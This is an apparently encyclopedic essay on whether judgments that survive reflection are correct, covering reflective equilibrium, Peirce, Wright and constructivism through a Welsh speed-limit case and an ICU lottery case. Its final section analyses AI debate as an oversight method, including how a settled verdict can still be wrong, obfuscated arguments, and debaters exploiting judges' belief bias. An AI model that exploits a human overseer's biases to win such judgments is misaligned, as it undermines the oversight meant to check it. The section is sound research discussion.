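# Whether judgments that are stable under reflection are true or correct

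## What it means for a judgment to survive reflection

A judgment is reflectively stable when its holder keeps it after thinking further, waiting, or hearing more arguments. People often sleep on a decision or try it out on a sceptical friend, and trust it more if they still hold it afterwards. Philosophers have built a method of justification, reflective equilibrium, on a disciplined version of this habit, and psychologists have measured how often judgments stay the same. How far stability bears on correctness remains in dispute. Correctness here means getting the answer right. The term is broader than truth, which makes it useful where people disagree about whether a question, such as a moral one, has any fact for the answer to match.

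### Two verdicts, a week later

Suppose a woman concludes that the lower speed limit in Wales has reduced road deaths. On the same day, she concludes that a hospital with one intensive-care bed left may draw lots between two patients who are equally likely to survive in it. A week later she still believes both.

Each verdict belongs to a real dispute. In September 2023, Wales made 20mph the default limit on restricted roads, which are mostly residential and busy pedestrian streets. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) reports that collisions on Welsh 20mph and 30mph roads fell by 22.5% between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, compared with 4.7% in England. The number of people killed or seriously injured on those Welsh roads fell by 11.0%. That figure combines deaths and serious injuries, so it does not directly test her claim about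 deaths.

Whether to choose patients by lottery became a practical question during the COVID-19 pandemic. An article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, summarised in *Lottery or Triage?*, recommended random allocation among patients with similar prognoses. Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues (2024) put the idea to 47 members of the public in *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens*. The participants treated a lottery as a last-resort tiebreaker, and most preferred to favour the younger patient.

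In the case of the speed limit, the fact that she hasn't changed her mind is little evidence about the roads, because deaths had either fallen or not before she formed a view. It would be stronger evidence if she had spent the week going through the collision records, since something in them could have changed her mind. The Welsh Government has also commissioned an evaluation, with a final report due in 2029, but its results may be hard to interpret. The UK's statistics regulator, OSR (2026), points out that official data on traffic volume by speed limit are lacking, and that volume and weather can both affect casualty figures. In May 2026 the Welsh Government (2026) had not decided whether the available traffic data were good enough to use. Still, the evaluation won't depend on her conviction, so its findings could contradict her view.

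A hospital could count how many patients survive under a lottery and under other systems, or ask families whether they accept the result, but neither would settle whether the hospital *may* draw lots. A person can check her judgment about that only against other judgments, her own or other people's. Stability therefore seems to matter more for moral judgments than for those that can be tested against facts, because there is little else to go on. For the same reason, it is harder to find out whether stability deserves any trust in moral cases.

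### Five things people call stability

"She hasn't changed her mind" can report at least five different results.

In the simplest sense, a judgment survives reflection if the person gives the same answer when asked again. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asking who should get the one available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of details and the left-right position shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. Each person's consistency score for a pair was the share of appearances in which they gave their more frequent answer. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and the lowest possible score is 0.5, but someone who tossed a coin at each of ten appearances would average about 0.62, because whichever patient they picked more often would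 count as their usual choice. On average, participants changed their answer 6–20% of the time, and more often on pairs with many considerations on both sides. Only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed the three sessions that the analysis required, so the results describe the more persistent participants.

A judgment can also survive reflection in a second sense, which is that the person gives the same answer after a delay. Keswani and colleagues pooled repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so their score does not isolate the effect of time. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) used a fixed gap. Participants rated whether people should act in sacrificial dilemmas, where saving some lives means losing another, and rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. About 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% changed enough that the participant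 made a judgment in one week and not in the other. How stable moral judgments look over a week therefore depends a good deal on whether one counts changes in the verdict or in its strength. The researchers examined three explanations for the changes and found evidence for none. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants faced the same medical triage choices on ten occasions over two weeks, and the best predictor of inconsistent answers was how difficult a person found the choice.

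A third test is whether a judgment holds after more private thought, rather than just the passage of time. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tried four standard ways of making people more careful with well-known philosophical cases: a forced delay before answering, a financial incentive, a demand for reasons, and a prompt towards analytic thinking. None of them changed the pattern of answers. However, the study compared groups, so it could have missed individuals switching in opposite directions. A few people did switch in the interviews behind *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). When the interviewer asked them to explain their view on whether a kidney patient's dependents matter, two of them changed it. A handful of interviews cannot show how common such changes are.

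The fourth test adds counterarguments. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) found that considering opposing reasons rarely led people to reverse a decision in a moral dilemma, and that people rated the reasons on their own side more favourably. A judgment can therefore survive counterarguments because they were weak, or because the person holding it rated them less favourably. But some judgments do change. One of the Canadian participants, who reported being completely against the lottery a week earlier, had come round to it by the day of the deliberation.

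Last, a judgment may or may not fit the principles its holder accepts. Suppose the woman in Cardiff believes, as OSR recommends, that comparing casualties before and after a change requires three years of data for each period. Then her verdict on the speed limit is not yet justified by her own rule, however many times she has repeated it.

A judgment can pass one of these tests and fail another. She might give the same answer about the speed limit every day for a month, then drop it within minutes of learning that nobody has good figures for how much traffic those roads now carry. She might defend the lottery against every objection her friends can think of, then notice that she also believes the young should come first. Conversely, a person torn between two well-developed moral outlooks may favour the lottery on Monday and the younger patient on Thursday, even though her verdict is consistent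 with her principles on both days.

Failing a test also does not always count against a judgment. Keswani and colleagues distinguish changes caused by fatigue or wandering attention from changes caused by exposure and reflection, and only the first kind is noise. Researchers cannot tell from a record of choices alone which kind it contains.

### The procedure of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers who give weight to stability usually have in mind a much more demanding form of the fifth test. Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955 for rules of logic. According to the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he proposed that a rule of inference is justified if it agrees with the particular inferences people accept, and that a particular inference should be rejected if it conflicts with a rule they refuse to give up. A gambler who has watched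 red come up six times may infer that black is due. If he also accepts that past spins have no effect on the next one, he has to give up one of the two, and on reflection he will usually give up the inference.

Rawls (1999, first published 1971) named the method reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* and applied it to justice. It starts from considered judgments, which a person makes with confidence and in circumstances that favour good judgment. Rawls leaves out judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The person then looks for general principles that would yield the considered judgments, finds where principles and judgments conflict, revises whichever is less credible, and repeats until they match. Any judgment or principle can be revised. Excluding hesitant judgments probably removes many unstable ones before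 reflection begins, since people waver most often on choices they find difficult.

The lottery case shows how reflection might proceed. The woman begins with her verdict that the hospital may draw lots between two patients with equal prospects. To explain this verdict, she proposes the principle that every patient has an equal claim to the bed. But that principle would also require a lottery between a patient with a 90% chance of survival and one with a 10% chance. She finds this unacceptable, and is surer of that than of the principle, so she restricts the principle to patients whose prospects are equal. Next she imagines two patients with equal prospects, one aged 25 and the other 80. The principle still implies a lottery, but she is inclined to save the younger patient, and it is far from obvious whether she should revise the principle or abandon the inclination.

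She might defend the lottery by saying that age, like race, is morally irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses the same argument about rationing medical care. Everyone ages, but people do not change race, so a rule that treats age groups differently over a whole lifespan need not leave any person worse off than another. If she accepts this, she loses her reason for ignoring age, and her verdict, which had lasted the week without trouble, now covers only patients of similar ages.

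### Narrow and wide

If she stopped after bringing her own cases and principles into line, she would have reached a *narrow* reflective equilibrium. Rawls describes this as a person's sense of justice more or less as it stands, with some irregularities smoothed out. People who start from different convictions can each do this and end with different sets, one utilitarian and another libertarian, and the process gives them no basis for deciding which set to accept.

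A *wide* equilibrium requires much more. She must consider rival principles that don't appeal to her, along with the philosophical arguments for and against them, and be willing to give up her initial judgments. She must also bring in background theories, moral and non-moral, about subjects such as psychology, economics, or what makes someone the same person over time. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the encyclopedia's current entry, describes Norman Daniels's condition that support for these theories must not come from the very judgments they are supposed to back up. If she believes a theory of fairness only because it favours lotteries, citing it in defence of the lottery counts the same conviction twice. Rawls drew the distinction in *A Theory of Justice* without using the words narrow and wide. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* notes that these terms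 became explicit in a later paper, *The Independence of Moral Theory*.

Background knowledge can greatly improve a factual verdict. Serious casualties fell by 11.0% on Welsh 20mph and 30mph roads, while over the same period they rose by 21.2% on roads with limits of 40mph or more. Senedd Research explains that one police force, Dyfed-Powys, had switched to a recording system that classes more injuries as serious. Adjusting for this changes the fall to 17.4% and the rise to 7.4%, which weakens any suggestion that the harm might simply have moved to faster roads. Someone who only made her verdict on the speed limit consistent with her other opinions about drivers would never have found this. Looking wider gives her evidence about the roads themselves. In the lottery case, looking wider mostly brings in more arguments, and it is an open question whether those connect her to anything beyond other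 people's considered judgments.

### A temporary fit or a final one

Writers use "reflective equilibrium" for two states that would prove very different things. One is the fit a person has reached for now between their judgments and principles. Rawls says "this equilibrium is not necessarily stable", since a new case or a closer look at the principles may upset it. The other is the state a person would reach after considering every plausible conception and all the relevant arguments. Rawls thinks moral philosophy is concerned with this second state, but he doubts that anyone can reach it. He leaves open whether it exists, whether there is only one, and whether the starting judgments or the order of reflection would affect where a person ends up.

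An observer can establish that a judgment has reached the temporary state by questioning its holder. To say that it belongs to the final state is to make a forecast about arguments that nobody may yet have thought of. The woman's week supports the forecast only a little, and how much depends on what she met with in the course of it. (AI researchers also call an agent "reflectively stable" in some respect if, given the chance to modify itself or build a successor, it would build only one that thinks the same way in that respect, as Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, defines it; an agent that would not rewrite its own goals is a separate subject.)

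### Three views of what survival shows

On the constitutive view, a judgment is correct because it survives suitable reflection, so if the verdict on the lottery would survive every relevant argument, no further fact could make it wrong. On the evidential view, survival is evidence that a judgment is correct, but its correctness does not depend on its survival. The same idea lies behind AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for answers and a judge decides who wins. On the coherence-only view, which draws on long-standing objections to reflective equilibrium, survival shows only that a person's judgments fit together.

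## The view that surviving reflection is what makes a judgment correct

The constitutive view appeals to people who think moral judgments can be right or wrong but who cannot say what sort of fact would make them so. Philosophers have stated several precise versions of it, which differ in what has to survive reflection and in the subjects they cover.

### Where investigation would end

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set out an early version of this view in 1878, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*. He defined truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example is measuring the speed of light. Different investigators use the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, or the methods of Fizeau or Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each investigator improves their method. Peirce attributes this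 to "a force outside of themselves", meaning that the investigators do not choose their conclusion.

Peirce saw that his definition of reality seems to make it depend on what people think. He answered that reality does not depend on what any finite number of people think, only on the opinion that investigation would reach if it went far enough. Humanity might accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasts and still be wrong, because a later species that investigated properly would reach a different opinion. He held that any question with a clear meaning, even one about a lost book or a forgotten event, has an answer that enough investigation would find. As support, he noted that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of.

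Peirce meant all this for questions that people settle by experience. He had little patience with philosophers who ask "what belief is most in harmony with their system". He complained that they are hard to move with facts but readily retract an opinion that conflicts with something they have said elsewhere. This nearly describes someone seeking a narrow reflective equilibrium. Using Peirce's definition to defend moral reflection therefore extends it beyond the subjects he had in mind.

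### Justification that nothing would overturn

Crispin Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, offers a version that suits morality better. He calls a statement *superassertible* if some state of information justifies it, and every enlargement or improvement of that information would still justify it. Wright (1998), in *Truth*, adds that an investigator must be able to reach that initial state of information in the actual world. An earlier wording, quoted in Hoffmann's *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, also requires the justification to survive any amount of scrutiny of its "pedigree", meaning where it came from. The definition requires the justification to keep holding as inquiry continues but, unlike some later readings of Peirce, does not require inquiry ever to be complete.

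Wright thinks truth consists in superassertibility in some subjects but not all. He starts from a list of platitudes that any property must satisfy to count as truth: a statement can be true without being justified and justified without being true, a statement that is true at one time is true at all times, and to assert something is to present it as true. Different properties might satisfy the list in different subjects. He compares truth to identity, which arguably consists in continuity through space and time for material objects and in something different for numbers. He argues that superassertibility satisfies the list wherever it makes no sense to suppose that a truth could be impossible in principle for humans to recognize. Comedy is his clearest case, since it is hard to make sense of a situation that is funny in a way no human could ever appreciate. Many people would say the same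 of morality, and on their view moral truth can be whatever moral thinking can justify and would still justify after any further consideration.

He defends that step partly by arguing against J. L. Mackie, who held that moral statements are meant to state truths but are all false, because the world contains no moral properties. Wright replies that people discussing morality already separate acceptable claims from unacceptable ones, by standards that are demanding and often give surprising results. If those standards are enough for criticizing moral claims, he sees no reason to define moral truth as something else that every claim then lacks. On the constitutive view, the woman in Cardiff can sincerely say that her verdict on the lottery is true without first finding a moral property in the hospital.

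### Principles that a procedure produces

A third version comes from political philosophy. Rawls's *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980) presents his theory of justice as a form of constructivism, in which a suitable procedure produces the principles of justice rather than discovering them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* quotes his boldest statement of this view: "Apart from the procedure of constructing these principles, there are no reasons of justice". The procedure is the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles in their own interest without knowing their talents, their place in society or their idea of a good life.

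Rawls uses reflective equilibrium to assess the original position itself, asking whether he has described it reasonably and whether the resulting principles fit considered judgments. On a constructivist reading, reflective equilibrium also determines what is just, so no fact about justice exists apart from what would survive the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments. Rawls supports this reading only in part. Knight quotes him describing reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths, and later claiming objectivity only for limited political purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* notes that he concentrated on facts of justice rather than moral facts in general.

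Sharon Street has gone much further. Guardo quotes her definition of a reason in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. It says that a consideration is a reason for a person because the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Her definition covers all reasons for action, and nobody else has to agree with the person's judgment.

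### Why the view suits the lottery better than the road deaths

If the lower speed limit has prevented deaths, some people are alive who would otherwise have died, and that would be so even if every investigator came to believe it had prevented none. Wright makes the same point with a frozen pond. The ice explains why someone believes that the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a person slips on the surface and why a thermometer there reads zero. A moral fact seems to have no such effects unless someone recognizes it. If the hospital may draw lots, it is hard to name anything that happens for that reason and would still happen if nobody thought about what hospitals may do.

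Disagreement also works differently in the two cases. Wright observes that when two photographs of one scene conflict, a camera must have malfunctioned or someone must have misused it. Similarly, if two people disagree about whether the limit reduced deaths, at least one has made a mistake, lacks information or has misleading data. But two people with the same survival figures can disagree about the lottery without either having missed anything. Wright thinks disputes over mercy killing and the moral status of animals are often like this, although he accepts that confusion, ignorance and prejudice cause many others.

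Some truths may also leave too little evidence to justify asserting them. If nobody can reconstruct the missing traffic figures for the Welsh roads, the limit may have saved lives even though no investigation could justify saying so. The claim that it did would then not be superassertible by Wright's definition, but it could still be true. Hoffmann gives more extreme examples, such as a statement of how much matter a particular black hole contains, and uses them against any theory that equates truth with superassertibility in every subject. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, raises the related difficulty that many tests can mislead even under ideal conditions. Comparing casualty figures is one such test.

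These examples do little to weaken Wright's narrower claim, because he would exclude the road deaths and black holes from it. A counterexample would need a reason that makes the lottery wrong even though no human being could ever appreciate it. Someone who believes that God has forbidden the drawing of lots, for purposes beyond human understanding, can describe such a reason. For that person the lottery resembles the road deaths, and Wright makes the same point about views that ground morality in the will of God.

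The constitutive view fails for astronomy. In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun imagine two sixteenth-century astronomers, a Copernican and a follower of Ptolemy, each with a position in reflective equilibrium and each equally skilled at using it. The Copernican still understands the planets better, because the Copernican theory fits the facts better. Baumberger and Brun conclude that equilibrium gives convincing but not conclusive reasons to think a position is close enough to the truth. Nobody has found comparable facts for a verdict about the lottery to fit. That makes the constitutive view more attractive there but does not establish it, since a sceptic could take the same absence to show that the verdict is neither correct nor incorrect.

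### Survival so far and survival without end

Suppose the constitutive view is right about the lottery, and the woman has kept her verdict for a week. What has she learned about whether her verdict is correct?

A verdict is superassertible if some state of information justifies it and *every* improvement on that state justifies it too. Her week of reflection took in a few of those improvements, and no finite period of reflection takes in all of them. Hoffmann points out that people in the year 1050 might have been justified in believing that the Sun goes round the Earth, given what they could then find out. The belief had survived everything they had met. Peirce himself concedes the same gap between surviving actual scrutiny and surviving every improvement in information when he remarks on an arbitrary claim that lasts as long as humanity does.

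A smaller gap comes before that one, because Wright's definition requires the *justification* for a verdict to survive, while an observer sees only that a person still holds the verdict. A person who favours the reasons on her own side may keep a verdict after an argument has destroyed the case for it. She may also give up a verdict that was still well supported because a friend argued loudly.

Neither a run of survivals nor a single failure can settle whether a verdict is superassertible. If on Thursday she meets an argument about age that really does defeat her case for the lottery, someone may find a flaw in that argument on Friday and restore her case for good. The definition requires only that the justification last from some point on, and that point can come after Thursday's defeat.

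Observed stability is therefore only evidence of correctness on both the constitutive and the evidential view. On the evidential view, it is evidence of a fact that would hold without any reflection, while on the constitutive view it is evidence of how reflection would go if it never stopped. This difference matters surprisingly little to someone deciding how far to trust a verdict. Either way, she has to ask what objections the verdict has met and how likely a mistaken one would have been to survive them. But if the constitutive view is right and her verdict already has its lasting justification, no sound assessment of new information can count decisively against it, whereas on the evidential view misleading evidence can do so even when the verdict is correct.

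If a defender of this view defines correctness as having survived reflection so far, then the belief that the Sun circles the Earth was correct in 1050 and became incorrect later. This conflicts with two of Wright's platitudes, that truth differs from justification and that a true statement stays true.

### Which reflection counts

Defenders of this view add conditions, typically that the reflection be well informed and unbiased, because a person who broods over a grievance for a month may reach a settled and terrible verdict. Knight summarises Rawls's conditions for considered judgments by saying that people should have the ability, opportunity and desire "to make the right decision". This is sensible advice about method, but it is circular as part of a definition of correctness, because it defines the right decision as the one people reach when they are able and willing to reach the right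 decision.

The word "unbiased" raises a similar problem. The Canadian participants' preference for the younger patient might be a prejudice against old people, which suitable reflection would remove, or a sound response to the fact that the younger patient has had fewer years of life. Anyone who decides which it is has already largely decided about the lottery.

One way to avoid this circularity is to describe the conditions in non-moral terms. The person knows the medical facts, has slept, is not frightened, has no stake in the outcome and has heard every argument anyone can offer. But this does not explain why a rested, well-informed person's verdict should *make* it permissible for a hospital to draw lots, and it does not exclude rested, well-informed people who began with vicious convictions.

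Wright instead appeals to the standards people already use in moral thinking, which they can refine as they go. Progress then means approaching an equilibrium, as judged by the same sensibilities that are being improved. Knight reports that most defenders of reflective equilibrium take a similar view of justification. They hold that people should work out what counts as justified while reflecting, with all the relevant theories in front of them, rather than decide it beforehand. This answers the charge of circularity fairly well, because at each stage a person relies on the standards reached so far and doesn't need a finished notion of correctness at the outset.

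Allowing the standards to change also makes the observer's position worse, because calling the woman's week of reflection suitable is then itself a provisional judgment. She may decide next year that she had been discounting the claims of the young and that her test of the verdict was poor. Wright also admits that the standards may turn out to be local to a culture, a period or even an age group, with nothing in them that would lead distant groups to agree.

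### When two people settle on opposite verdicts

Suppose the woman's verdict would survive every argument she could meet. Suppose also that a man in Toronto, after equally careful reflection, settles for good on the view that the hospital must give the bed to the younger patient. His verdict forbids what hers permits. If surviving reflection makes a verdict correct, his meets that standard as well as hers does, so either both are correct or neither is.

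Under Wright's definition, two contradictory verdicts cannot both be superassertible if the two people share standards of justification and can pool their information. If both verdicts were superassertible, each would stay justified whatever information anyone added, so both would stay justified after the two people pooled everything they knew. But the same information, judged by the same standards, cannot justify both a claim and its denial. A lasting conflict therefore has to come from different standards or from information that people cannot combine.

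If the standards differ, a defender can say that each verdict is correct relative to its holder, as Street's definition allows for reasons. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, explain that few people like this result because torture could then be wrong for one person and not for another, when its wrongness seems to have nothing to do with what anyone believes. There is also a more practical problem. The hospital has one bed, and it cannot work out what to do from a rule that is correct for her and a contrary rule that is correct for him.

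The alternative is to require that a verdict survive everyone's reflection, as Peirce's definition does, and to conclude that neither of the conflicting verdicts is correct. Wright says that people hesitate to call either opinion true when a disagreement about comedy is intractable, and someone might accept the same about triage. The number of moral questions without a correct answer would then depend on how often reflection leads people to agree, which is an empirical matter. It would be odd if one stubborn dissenter could stop everyone else's verdict from being correct, but a defender who wants to exclude him must explain why his reflection doesn't count.

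Some constructivists deny that careful reasoners could end up so far apart on basic duties. As Kenneth Walden describes the dispute, followers of Kant such as Christine Korsgaard hold that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to the categorical imperative, roughly the demand to act only on principles one could will for everyone, and that specific duties follow from it. Followers of Hume, including Street, reply that practical reasoning as such commits people to very little, and that their reasons depend on what they happen to value. Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument may not be specific enough to settle the question of the lottery, since drawing lots and youngest first both look like rules that a person could will for everyone.

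### Relativism or a disguised appeal to intuition

Since the 1970s, critics have made versions of an argument against reflective equilibrium in general that rests on the same difficulty. If only the fit between judgments and principles counts, the method cannot choose between incompatible sets that fit equally well, and the result is relativism. A defender can try to avoid this by saying that some of the starting judgments deserve trust before any fitting begins. But then the justification depends on those judgments, and the defender is relying on intuition, which reflective equilibrium was supposed to make unnecessary.

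Wright describes a parallel choice for philosophers who think truth in general consists in coherence. In Bertrand Russell's example, a detailed and consistent story could have Bishop Stubbs hanged for murder, although he died of natural causes. The coherence theorist must either say that the hanging is true relative to that story, or give special standing to certain beliefs, such as those that people actually hold. Wright argues that both answers fail for facts that could have been otherwise, because which beliefs people actually hold is itself such a fact, and coherence cannot account for it. This objection is close to decisive for the road deaths, since invented collision records can be as consistent as the real ones. He leaves more room for coherence in ethics, where he thinks general moral principles, though not their application to cases, might be true because of how they relate to a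 basic set.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä, who defend reflective equilibrium, accept that some judgments need credibility of their own but deny that this defeats the method. On their view, considered judgments start with modest credibility, remain open to revision, and can gain further support by fitting together. Traditional intuitionists, by contrast, treat some moral truths as self-evident. Critics reply that the interesting question is now why considered judgments deserve any trust to begin with, and that the search for equilibrium doesn't explain this.

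According to Knight, T. M. Scanlon resists the charge of relativism. He argues that the woman can accept that the man in Toronto has followed the method conscientiously without accepting that his principles are justified. She can re-examine the steps where they diverged and ask who chose better. If she finds no fault on either side, she may conclude that the two positions are equally well justified. Scanlon regards this as pluralism and not as a threat to objectivity.

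Both answers defend reflective equilibrium as a way of *justifying* judgments, and both raise problems for the view that it makes them correct. If considered judgments are credible because they are likely to be true, then reflection is not what makes them true, and the defender has moved to the evidential view. If the woman can say that the man took a wrong turn, even though his verdict would survive everything he could ever consider, then surviving reflection is not enough to make a verdict correct. A constitutive theorist can avoid the first problem by reading "credible" as "likely to last", so that trusting a considered judgment means predicting that it will survive reflection. This requires no intuition of independent moral facts. But the woman's prediction and the man's might both come true, and the theorist is then left with relativism again, unless something like Korsgaard's argument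 works or the theorist is willing to say that neither verdict is correct.

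## The argument from AI debate that a settled verdict is evidence of truth

Surviving an argument is evidence that a verdict is true only if false verdicts survive less often than true ones. The woman in Cardiff can try out her view of the speed limit on her friends, but they may be too ill informed or polite to find what is wrong with it. Researchers in AI safety have proposed a harder test, in which the opponent is an AI system trained to win arguments. They proposed it because developers train AI systems partly by asking people to rate answers, which fails when an answer is too complicated for people to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests that a person could still judge correctly between two such systems arguing against each other. The paper's reasons make up an unusually detailed argument for the evidential view.

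### The debate game

Two AI agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries only to win. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same, so an agent that expects the true answer to win can argue for it.

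Debate is meant to help the judge reach correct answers that she could not have found or checked alone. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good. But if two strong programs play on from that move to the end, the novice can count the score, and the result is some evidence of whether the move was good.

### One path through the tree

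Their main example is a person who asks two agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday and judges their answers. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, so the judge now prefers Alaska. Bob points out that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali. Alice resigns if she has no reply that would change the judge's mind again.

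These four statements are one path through the complete reason for choosing Bali, which is a tree of every objection to each destination, every reply to each objection, and so on. No judge could read the whole tree. The judge can rely on a single path only because strong players chose it. Alice wanted to win and could have objected to the heat, the cost or the length of the flight. If one of those objections would have won, a strong player would have raised it instead of the passport. Alice's defeat on the passport is therefore evidence that the other objections would have failed too.

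The rules keep the debate to a single line of argument. An agent that abandons its argument loses, so Alice could not have won by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, since Bali had already beaten Alaska. An agent also needs to expose only one flaw in its opponent's case, even if the opponent has made several points. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, a speaker is penalized for leaving a point unanswered, so the debate has to cover many points.

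### Where the judge's opinion has to settle

The game first uses stability to decide when to stop. It ends when the losing agent thinks that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is not enough to end it. She might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement, because she had forgotten about her passport, and sure of Alaska after the third, because she had never heard of the expedited service.

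In their list of ways debate could fail, Irving and colleagues write that further argument should be unconvincing by the final statement. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind then, the method is not working. They propose checking this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges did state their current beliefs between turns. In the holiday example, the judge's answers, starting after Bob's opening, would be Bali, Alaska, Bali, and would then have to stay at Bali whatever Alice argued next.

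This is a far more demanding test than a week of private thought. By resigning, Alice predicts that even arguments nobody has made yet would not change the judge's verdict, and she has the most to gain from finding one that would. But she is predicting only how the judge would respond, and she would resign just as quickly to a judge whom no argument could reach as to one who had understood the matter correctly. So far, the argument shows only that the judge's verdict has settled.

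### Why lying is supposed to be harder

Inferring that a settled verdict is true depends on the separate claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this claim central. If it holds, an agent that defends a false answer against a strong opponent will usually lose, so a settled verdict will usually be true. They say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

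"AI Safety via Debate" supports this argument with a game in which two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge cannot. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice honestly says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, has to invent another explanation, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further claims about the surrounding picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. When the researchers played the game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie.

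In debate, the liar loses because the argument ends at something the judge can see for herself, such as the score in a game of Go. Irving and colleagues accept that debate cannot help with a coin toss if nobody shows the judge the coin. An argument about whether the speed limit reduced casualties could end at a line in the collision records. An argument about whether a hospital may draw lots would more likely end at a statement such as "a year of life is worth as much at 80 as at 25", which the judge either accepts or does not. Irving and colleagues note that someone could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where the judge may start with a mistaken moral sentiment.

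The central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, is partly about the judge, because in this game a statement refutes a lie only if it convinces her.

### A settled verdict that is wrong

Suppose the holiday begins in four weeks and the judge would enjoy Bali more than Alaska. The expedited passport service takes two weeks, so Bali is the right answer. But the judge is convinced that no passport arrives in less than six weeks. She once waited that long, and she dismisses every claim of a faster service, including the one on the passport office's website, as sales talk.

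In a small version of the tree, Bob defends Bali and Alice has two possible objections. An open-minded judge and the judge with the false premise would settle on the following verdicts after Bob's best reply.

| Alice's objection | Bob's best reply | Open-minded judge | Judge with the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali is too hot | You prefer heat to cold | Bali | Bali |
| Your passport won't arrive in time | The expedited service takes two weeks | Bali | Alaska |

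A strong player works backwards from the ends of the tree. Against the open-minded judge, Alice loses the argument for Alaska whichever objection she raises. Against the other judge, she chooses the passport objection. Bob can cite the website or change the subject to the beaches, but neither helps, because the judge thinks she cannot get there. Bob resigns. The judge's opinion is wrong, even though both agents have played as well as the game allows and no further statement would change it.

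Asking the judge for her opinion after each statement would not reveal the problem, because her opinion would stop changing, as it should in a successful debate. If the agents choose their own answers, the record may look even better, because training would teach both of them to say Alaska to this judge and she would hear no disagreement.

Irving and colleagues themselves ask whether any argument could convince a judge who already believes the false statement with which an agent opens. People are prone to belief bias, meaning they assess an argument more by whether they already believe its conclusion than by whether it is valid. Skilled agents would probably learn to influence this bias, which would help if it is easier to reduce than to strengthen and do harm otherwise. The paper suggests remedies such as training judges, choosing better ones, or identifying and avoiding questions that people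 cannot judge.

The researchers' own experiment with handwritten digits shows a milder version of the problem. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing six pixels to a third program, the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9. For example, a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by pointing to a blank space where an 8 would have ink.

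A verdict can also settle on the wrong answer even when the judge is reliable. Bob may resign because he cannot find the flaw in Alice's argument, though she would have conceded the flaw at once if he had pointed it out. Researchers call an argument obfuscated if it contains a mistake that neither debater can find with the computing power available. Alice can benefit from the mistake without knowing where it is.

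### Why the PSPACE theorem does not close the gap

A theorem in the 2018 paper may seem to supply the missing step. It concerns PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The theorem states that for any problem in this class, there is a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning reasonably fast, for which best play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Without an opponent, such a judge can verify only answers that come with a short proof.

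The proof relies on a standard fact about PSPACE. For every problem in the class there is a fast checking program H such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The answer is yes exactly when Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on, until the judge, H, accepts the result. That is the same as Alice having a winning strategy, so she can force a win if the answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no.

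Counting prime numbers shows how much a judge can achieve with simple checks. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26. Bob asks for the count in each half, and Alice says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to divide that range too. After at most seven divisions they are arguing about one number. If it is 91, Alice has to call it prime, and the judge can divide it by 7. The judge has then caught a false claim about a hundred numbers by doing some addition and checking one of them. The same procedure works for ranges far too long for anyone to count.

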